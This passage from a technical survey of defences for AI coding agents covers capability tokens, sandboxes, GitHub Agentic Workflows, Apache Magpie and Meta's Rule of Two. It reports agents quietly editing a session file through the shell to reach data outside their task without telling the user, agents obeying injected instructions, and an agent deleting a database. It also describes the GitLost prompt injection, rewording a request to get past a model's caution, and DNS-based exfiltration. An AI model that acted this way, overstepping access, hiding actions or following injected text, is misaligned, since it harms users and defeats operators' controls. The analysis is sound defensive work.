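These results depend on the agent acting only through tools that the system checks. Suresh and Gao assume that an attacker can't bypass AgentCap's tool interface, and Santos-Grueiro makes no claim about unchecked shell access. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that shows why this condition matters.

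They gave agents tasks from a hotel management service. The user's account had access to three hotels but was working on one, and the experiment counted a leak whenever the agent obtained another hotel's data. Baig and colleagues tested three versions of the tools:

- The agent supplied a hotel number, and the server checked that the account could access that hotel.
- The agent couldn't supply a hotel number, because the server took it from the session.
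- The agent supplied a hotel number as before, but also had an instruction to stay with the current hotel.

The study included 373 trials with eight model configurations. In some trials, the user made a plausible request for another hotel's figures as a comparison. The agent could supply a hotel number in 41 of these trials, and 26 of those produced a leak. The server accepted every attempt. It is debatable whether these count as leaks, since the user asked for the data and the account had access to it. But they show that an ordinary access check lets the model choose among three hotels.

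Removing the hotel number stopped agents from requesting another hotel through the tool, but 12 of 56 trials with the plausible request still produced a leak. In each of the 12, the agent used its shell to change the session's hotel and didn't tell the user. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this in 11 of its 13 trials and GPT-5.4 mini in 1 of its 13. The change was possible because the test stored the session's hotel in an unsigned file that the agent could edit.

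Every agent that did this had a shell, and the agents without one caused no leaks with this version of the tool. Baig and colleagues first thought shell access was the deciding factor. But the agents without a shell also used different, much smaller models, so the researchers ran paired trials with Claude Opus 5, keeping the prompt, hotel tools and session settings the same. In one set, Claude had only the hotel tools. In the other, it also had a shell and could read, write and search files. Each set had 45 trials across the three versions of the tools. The table gives the results for the version with no hotel number.

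| Claude's access | Trials | Leaks | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel tools only | 15 | 0 | 0% to 20% |
| Hotel tools, shell and files | 15 | 0 | 0% to 20% |

Shell and file access made no measurable difference to Claude's behavior. The earlier leaks required this access, because an agent that can't write to a file can't change it, but access alone wasn't enough to cause them. Baig and colleagues conclude that whether an agent does what its access allows depends on the model's disposition. An operator can control the access, but a model update may change the disposition. In another part of the study, for example, GPT-5.4 mini followed all 18 injections that posed as official instructions, while three GPT-5.6 models followed none of 15.

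The paired trials produced no leaks in either condition, but with only 15 trials per condition, the true rate could still be as high as 20%. The relevant sample is even smaller, because the trials included several kinds of request and all 12 earlier leaks followed the plausible one. In the whole study, Claude received that request without being able to supply a hotel number in only 13 trials, so at most 13 of the 30 paired trials tested the situation in which other models had changed the file. If the paired trials were split evenly among three kinds of request, Claude faced that situation with a shell only five times, and zero leaks in five trials would be consistent with a true rate of up to 43%.

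The result also doesn't carry over to other models. The Gemini agents couldn't have changed the file without write access, so the access clearly mattered for them. The study covers only one service, and three of its four authors work for the company that runs that service.

The actual hotel service stores the user's access rights in a signed token, which an agent can't alter without the signing key. The service rejected all seven kinds of missing or invalid credentials that Baig and colleagues tried.

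### Deciding what a task needs

A token can enforce a limit, but someone first has to choose the right limit. This is easy for the bug-sorting job, which needs only a label and a reply, but harder for a large application. Suresh and Gao's analysis tool found that two rules in a sample customer-service policy conflicted, so the agent could never delete a customer. A developer would probably notice that mistake when a task failed, but an overly generous rule can go unnoticed until an attacker uses it. Some of the attacks that still succeeded against AgentCap used arguments the policy didn't protect, or information it hadn't marked as untrusted.

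Software can suggest the permissions instead. Veski and colleagues trained a text-matching model to compare a user's request with descriptions of more than 3,100 operations. About 91% of requests received every permission they needed, and 2.1% received none of them, compared with 53% for a language model. The matching model also removed 99.5% of unnecessary permissions. That is much better than giving an agent the user's full access, although nearly one request in ten would still lack a permission it needed.

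Veski and colleagues think that no system can derive perfectly minimal permissions from every request. If a user asks for the average salary of a project's developers, for example, the HR service may have no operation to calculate it. The agent then needs permission to read individual salaries, and that permission may also cover the chief executive's. CAPMAS records the original request in the token and uses a language model to look for actions that don't fit the request. This check may catch an attempt to read the chief executive's salary, but it means relying on a model's judgement again.

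ToolFence completed fewer tasks under attack when its plan was too rigid. On ASB with Llama 3.3 70B, removing its ability to add permissions reduced the completion rate from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the undefended agent's 40.1%. The reviewing model is therefore useful, but Li and colleagues report that it sometimes approved overly broad permissions.

Permissions have to cover the arguments of a call as well as the tool. When Li and colleagues stopped checking where sensitive arguments came from, the attack success rate rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. This check can't help if the user's own request is wrong. In one AgentDojo task, the user's request misidentified an attacker's account as their new landlord's, and ToolFence wrongly accepted five payment proposals because the account number did come from the user.

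### Permitted actions that combine harmfully

An agent might properly have permission to read a customer's record and to send an email, but using both could leak the record. AgentCap lets a developer forbid such combinations. The customer-service policy forbids six of the 28 possible pairs of permissions. The analysis tool found no remaining pair that would let an agent both read sensitive data and communicate with outsiders.

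Suresh and Gao describe the rule as applying to permissions that the agent holds at the same time. But Santos-Grueiro points out that withdrawing a permission doesn't erase what the agent has already read. If permission to read a record expires before the agent asks to send an email, the record may still be in the agent's conversation. A safe rule would have to cover earlier permissions too.

Rules about pairs can also be too strict. If a developer forbids a combination of three permissions, AgentCap forbids every pair among them. Microsoft advises against combining untrusted input, secrets and outside communication. An AgentCap rule expressing this advice would also stop an agent with no untrusted input from using a secret to contact an outside service.

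Attacks that develop over many steps are even harder to stop. With Qwen3-max, 29.4% of AgentLAB attacks succeeded against ToolFence. These attacks spread misleading information across several records, so a harmful action can look like a necessary part of the user's task. If the reviewer wrongly grants permission for that action, the monitor will allow it even when the monitor is working correctly.

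Limits on when and how often an agent can use a permission help. Li and colleagues tested this on 285 unauthorised proposals. A rule that checked only the tool accepted about 89% of them. Checking where the arguments came from reduced this to 81%, adding a check on the stage of the task reduced it to 41%, and adding a limit on the number of uses reduced it to 1.75%. The last two reductions are partly a product of the test, because Li and colleagues had added proposals that used a permission at the wrong stage or too many times. The results show that each limit stops the kind of misuse it targets, but they don't measure how common each kind is.

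### Copied tokens

Anyone who holds a macaroon can use it, unless its caveats prevent them. A shell command that can read the macaroon can copy it, just as it could copy an API key. Someone with a copied macaroon can usually do less damage than with a copied key, because the macaroon permits less and may expire sooner. A caveat that names a network address can stop a thief from using the macaroon elsewhere, but it doesn't stop another program on the same machine from using it.

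Narrowing a token also does little to protect it if the agent can still read the original. In CAPMAS, a coordinating agent keeps its broader token so that it can make several narrower copies. A program that read the coordinator's files or memory might find the broader token.

Some agents in the hotel experiment used other trials' session files. A signature wouldn't prevent this, because the borrowed file is valid and unaltered. The server also logged these requests under the session's owner, so one Claude trial initially appeared to have obeyed an injected instruction when another agent had made the request. An operator investigating a real incident could blame the wrong agent in the same way.

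AgentCap makes a copied token less useful by checking which agent presents it and in which session. But the gateway must reliably identify the agent, and programs that share a container and user account may be hard to tell apart. Portico stores the permission on the server and gives the agent only a reference, which is useless outside the task. Other code in the same task might still use the reference before it expires. It is safer to keep the token outside the sandbox, as a credential proxy does with ordinary keys, and have the gateway attach it to approved calls.

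For the bug-sorting job, a dedicated tool outside the sandbox can already limit the agent to one report, so capability tokens would add little. They are more useful when an agent's permissions change during a task or when it passes work to other agents. In both cases, they replace ambient authority only for actions that go through the gateway, so an agent with a shell still needs a sandbox.

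## How do deployments combine these measures, and what do they cost?

GitHub Agentic Workflows applies most of these measures to a single job. GitHub launched it in February 2026 to run agents such as Claude, Codex and Copilot on its automation service. A maintainer describes a task in a text file, and a compiler turns it into a job with fixed permissions, tools and network destinations. In strict mode, the compiler rejects any workflow that gives the agent itself write access to the repository.

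### One bug report in GitHub's pipeline

According to GitHub's security documentation, a stranger's bug report would go through these steps:

1. GitHub checks whether the person who triggered the run has a permitted role. The maintainers have to admit everyone here, since strangers file the reports.
2. A program cleans the report's text. It removes links to unapproved sites and turns HTML tags into plain text, but an instruction in ordinary sentences passes through unchanged.
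3. The agent job downloads the repository, restores cached files and starts the agent in a container with read-only access to GitHub.
4. The agent works on the report. Its web traffic goes through a firewall, its tool calls through a gateway, and its requests to the model through a proxy that holds the model key.
5. When the agent finishes, the job masks any secrets it finds in the output files, uploads the output and saves the cache.
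6. A second agent, with no write permission, looks for leaked secrets and malicious changes in the output and returns a pass or a fail.
7. If the output passes, separate jobs add the label and post the reply, each with only the write permission it needs.

| Part | Isolation or scrubbing | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's container | Isolation | An attack on the runner's kernel or container software |
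| Firewall | Isolation | Data sent to a permitted site |
| Tool gateway | Isolation | Any call that its tokens and tool list allow |
| Model-key proxy | Both | Model requests from other code in the container |
| Hidden files | Scrubbing, enforced by the container | Secrets in files that nobody listed |
| Masking of output | Scrubbing | Encoded or altered copies of a secret |
| Separate write jobs | Isolation | A permitted action with harmful content |

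GitHub explains that the gateway runs each MCP server in its own container and that only the gateway has access to the servers' credentials. In Guan's attack on Copilot, a shell command read tokens from an MCP server running beside it. In GitHub's design, a container boundary separates the shell from the MCP servers. The gateway starts those containers through the Docker socket, so GitHub has to trust the gateway completely and hides the socket from the agent.

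The masking step looks for exact copies of known secrets, so like other output redaction it can miss altered ones. This matters less here because the agent's container isn't supposed to hold any secrets. The second agent normally uses the same model service as the first, with different instructions. It reads output that a stranger may have influenced, so the stranger could presumably try to mislead it too, but the worst it can do is pass something it should have stopped.

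GitHub assumes that an attacker may control everything in the agent's container. It excludes side channels and covert channels from its threat model and trusts the runner's hardware, kernel and container software. A kernel flaw like Copy Fail could therefore break the separation between containers. Maintainers who want a stronger boundary can run the agent in one of Docker's small virtual machines, which Docker says became an option in version 0.82.9.

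The firewall also probably doesn't stop an agent from leaking data through name lookups. Its GitHub documentation from February 2026 describes limiting lookups to trusted servers, Google's by default, to prevent this. The limit blocks direct queries to an attacker's server, but a trusted server still has to query the attacker's server about names in the attacker's domain, and an agent can hide data in those names.

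### Folders the agent can write to

In February, GitHub's documentation listed unrestricted file access as a known limitation of the firewall. An agent could read SSH keys and cloud logins in the runner's home folder. GitHub advised keeping secrets in environment variables instead, but acknowledged in the same passage that the agent could read those too.

This happened because the container received the runner's whole file system. The developers fixed it by sharing only selected folders and covering known credential files, such as saved logins for Docker and npm, with empty files. In March, GitHub described a related arrangement that shares the whole file system read-only and places empty folders over selected paths. Both arrangements hide secrets only in locations that someone has listed in advance.

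GitHub's reference documentation, *Sandbox Configuration*, describes looser restrictions than the March description. It lists the home folder, the workspace and the temporary folder as writable, and only system folders as read-only. The runner disappears after the job, which limits the harm, but later steps of the same job run outside the agent's container. If one of those steps loads a settings file from the home folder, the agent could influence that step by changing the file, much as agents influenced trusted programs in Pillar's findings.

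The cache leaves a similar gap. In GitHub's diagram, the job saves the cache before the second agent inspects the output, so a failed inspection can prevent a label from being applied but can't prevent a file from being cached. GitHub's June 2026 cache rule reduces this risk, except in scheduled jobs.

In April 2026, GitHub published a security review of the firewall that found no known way past it. The review also cites a recent escape test in which the agent refused a hostile prompt. That result is encouraging, but it is better evidence about the model than about the firewall, which has to work when the model doesn't refuse.

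### GitLost

In July 2026, Noma Security disclosed a leak it called GitLost. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes the workflow Noma tested, which ran when someone assigned an issue. The workflow read the issue's title and text, and it could post a public comment and read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. Noma's researchers wrote a public issue that looked like a request from a sales executive, and the agent copied a file from a private repository into its reply.

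The agent's token let it read private code, and the write job posted a comment because comments were a permitted output. The agent did not steal a key or leave its container. GitHub warns in its documentation that its staged checks don't protect against wrongly allocated permissions. The researchers got past the model's own caution by rewording the request.

The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reported that there was no code fix when the flaw became public. According to Forkast, GitHub's advice includes limiting each agent's token to one repository and restricting what public-facing workflows can write. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* treats GitLost as a flaw in the product, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* emphasizes the workflow's excessive permissions. Expert Insights'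 reading fits the evidence better. Still, a compiler that already rejects write access could also warn a maintainer when a job combines public issues with a token for private repositories.

GitHub's gateway has a filter that could help. In public repositories, the filter by default limits the agent to content from owners, members and collaborators. But the bug-sorting agent has to search earlier reports for duplicates, and strangers wrote most of those reports. The maintainers would have to relax the filter or approve reports individually.

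Mistakes in this kind of workflow are fairly common. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) reports a search of 13,392 agent workflows on GitHub's automation service, most of which would not have had this product's protections. A program traced whether text from issues, pull requests and comments could reach an agent and then influence a sensitive action. It flagged 519 possible flaws, and the researchers confirmed that 496 were exploitable, about one for every 27 workflows. The program may have missed others.

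### Apache Magpie's four layers

A developer's own computer has no disposable runner and no separate job to make the changes. *RFC-AI-0002* (Potiuk, 2026) describes Apache Magpie's four-layer alternative.

| Layer | What it does | A gap its developers admit |
|---|---|---|
| Clean environment | Starts the agent with a short list of variables | Tools that relied on the missing variables stop working |
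| Operating-system sandbox | Restricts the files and sites that shell commands can reach | It doesn't cover the harness's own file tools |
| Permission rules | Stop the agent's tools from opening credential files or running certain programs | A command written another way can avoid a rule |
| Confirmation | Asks the user before actions that others can see, such as pushing code | Users stop reading frequent prompts |

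The clean environment scrubs credentials, and the sandbox isolates the process. The permission rules do some of both, because they hide files but depend on the harness to apply them.

GitHub's command-line program shows how hard it is to let an agent use a credential without seeing it. In the configuration that Potiuk describes, the agent's reading tool couldn't read the program's saved login, but shell commands could, and one of them could have returned the token to the agent. In the better arrangement in Apache Magpie's companion guide, sandboxed commands can't read the login, and GitHub's program runs outside the sandbox. But the sandbox then no longer filters that program's network traffic, so the user's confirmation is the main control on what it does.

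Asking for confirmation too often can make users less attentive to each prompt. Magpie's rules once asked the user about every use of GitHub's program, including harmless reads. Potiuk estimates that a sweep across thirty projects could produce a hundred prompts, and that "the hundredth gets the attention the first deserved". The developers responded by writing a small program that can only read, whatever arguments it receives, so it runs without asking. They wrote a second for changes, which needs approval each time. They also considered basing approval on which part of the agent made the request, but the agent supplies that information itself and could give a false answer.

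For extra protection, a user can keep the code-signing key on a hardware device that must be touched before it signs. An injected instruction can't supply that touch. However, the recommended setting accepts one touch for 15 seconds, so a second signature in that time needs no further approval.

Secrets in the project folder remain exposed, and Magpie's developers admit other gaps. Permitted sites such as GitHub accept uploads, and any MCP server the user installed for all projects brings its own credentials into the session. Potiuk lists unfiltered network access on the Mac as another gap, but the companion guide describes a proxy that filters this traffic.

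### Meta's Rule of Two

A maintainer can check any of these designs against Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta argues, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

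The reasoning is that theft by prompt injection needs all three properties, because hostile text has to reach the agent, and the agent has to reach something valuable and send the result somewhere. Meta's example is an email assistant, which could avoid one of the properties by reading only messages from trusted senders, working without private data, or sending only mail that goes to trusted recipients or that a person has checked. If a task needs all three at once, it should have human supervision or another reliable check.

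An agent may also change its permissions during a session. It could browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

GitLost supports the rule. The workflow had all three properties, and limiting its token to the public repository would have removed its access to private data. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security researcher's commentary, welcomed the rule as a hard boundary at a time when some developers still talked about fixing prompt injection in the model. Evoke Security (2025) called the rule a good step but argued that its logic was faulty, using Meta's email assistant as an example.

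There are at least two reasons for doubt. The rule applies to a single session, but an attack can pass through several. A maintainer who thought the model key in Cline's issue-sorting job was unimportant might have decided that the job satisfied the rule, but an attacker could still get from that job to the publishing tokens through the shared cache. The rule also permits an agent to have sensitive access and the power to change things as long as its input is trustworthy, but the agent that deleted PocketOS's database did so without any hostile input.

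Meta accepts much of this. It lists agents' mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems the rule doesn't solve, and warns that a user may approve a request without reading it. The rule helps maintainers find dangerous combinations, but they still have to limit each permission.

### What the measures cost

Isolation need not add much start-up time or use much memory. Even a Firecracker virtual machine starts in far less time than a model usually takes to answer. GitHub's firewall uses up to three containers, and operators can download the container images in advance to shorten start-up. The inspection step adds a second model run to every job, which may cost more than the sandbox itself.

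Broken tools are a more serious problem. GitHub warns that many coding agents expect full access to the machine and fail in an ordinary container. Reinstalling every compiler and library inside the container would repeat setup already done on the runner and require allowing more download sites. GitHub instead shares the runner's programs and folders with the container, which is why the agent can write to the home folder. The firewall also blocks everything except web traffic and approved name lookups, so an agent that needs SSH can't connect without extra rules.

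GitHub's firewall decrypts traffic only if the maintainers want to filter individual pages. It then makes a new certificate for each run, limits it to a day and deletes its private key afterwards. Decryption breaks programs that accept only a particular certificate from a service.

Someone also has to maintain the rules. GitHub offers ready-made groups of sites for Python, Node.js and other tools, which save work but may permit more than a job needs. Magpie's developers recommend reviewing the allowlist whenever someone adds a tool, checking installed MCP servers every quarter, and testing the whole setup after each Claude Code update. The tests are worthwhile because an update can silently allow actions that were previously blocked.

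Updating quickly brings in security fixes sooner but risks adopting a faulty release. Magpie normally waits seven days before adopting a new version of its Linux sandbox tools, in case the release has a problem. It used to pin the version of Claude Code as well, but now installs the latest release because delaying security fixes seemed more dangerous. GitHub (2025) withdrew versions 0.25.21 to 0.25.39 of the firewall over a bug that affected billing, and tells users on the project page to replace them.

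### A laptop and a service with many customers

Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* distinguishes a developer's laptop from a service that handles many customers' data. On a laptop, the agent needs the developer's editor, tools and some logins, and the developer is usually there to approve unusual actions. Potiuk calls a virtual machine or container the strongest isolation, but didn't make it Magpie's baseline because it would interrupt this way of working.

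Other tools for personal computers make similar compromises. Stanford's jai, a sandbox for command-line programs, gives up some of Docker's isolation so that users don't have to prepare an image, connect folders or reconcile user accounts. GitHub's local sandbox lets an agent change its workspace by default, and the user decides whether Git credentials are available inside it.

A service with many customers has more reason to use a strong boundary. A hostile customer might attack the others, who can't inspect the sandbox or approve each command. The operator can also prepare one sandbox image and use it for thousands of sessions, while developers each have to adapt a sandbox to their own computer.

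Laptops get weaker isolation for the sake of convenience, but the stakes there can be just as high. The Nx malware, for example, found valuable credentials on developers' machines. It seems reasonable to use a light sandbox for familiar projects and a virtual machine for a stranger's repository. The virtual machine should have its own copy of the project. Docker's *Workspace trust* warns that when a sandbox shares the original folder, the agent's changes appear on the host immediately, and it advises users to review them like a pull request from an untrusted contributor.

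### The bug-sorting job configured three ways

The maintainers could set up their job in any of these ways:

- **Scrubbed only.** The harness holds all three keys and removes them from the environment of each shell command. Everything runs on the CI runner under one user account.
- **Isolated only.** The whole agent runs in a container with an egress allowlist, but the maintainers pass the three keys into it.
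- **Both, with a proxy.** The agent runs in the container without any keys. A proxy outside holds the model key, a separate job holds the repository token, and the maintainers don't supply the publishing key.

| What is at risk | Scrubbed only | Isolated only | Both, with a proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model key | Exposed if a tool can read the harness's memory or environment | Any command can copy it | The agent can use it but not copy it |
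| Repository token | Exposed in the same way | Any command can copy it | The agent can request only a label and a reply |
| Publishing key | Exposed in the same way, or through a copy in a file | Any command can copy it | Absent |
| Other files on the runner | Readable | Only shared folders are readable | Only shared folders are readable |
| Outside network | Open | Permitted sites only | Permitted sites only |
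| Shared cache | Open to tampering if the job can save to it | The same | The same, unless the maintainers turn it off |
| False labels and misleading replies | Possible | Possible | Possible, within the write job's limits |

For this job, scrubbing alone protects the keys better than isolation alone. An attacker must get around scrubbing by finding a way into the harness, such as the file reader that Microsoft (2026) tested in Claude Code. With only isolation, a command can print the keys from its own environment, and the agent can post them in its public reply. The container does protect the rest of the runner, but a temporary machine holds little else worth stealing.

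The third setup takes more work, though GitHub Agentic Workflows already includes the container, the proxy and the separate write jobs. The maintainers would still have to limit the token to this repository, turn off caching and allow only one label and one reply per report.
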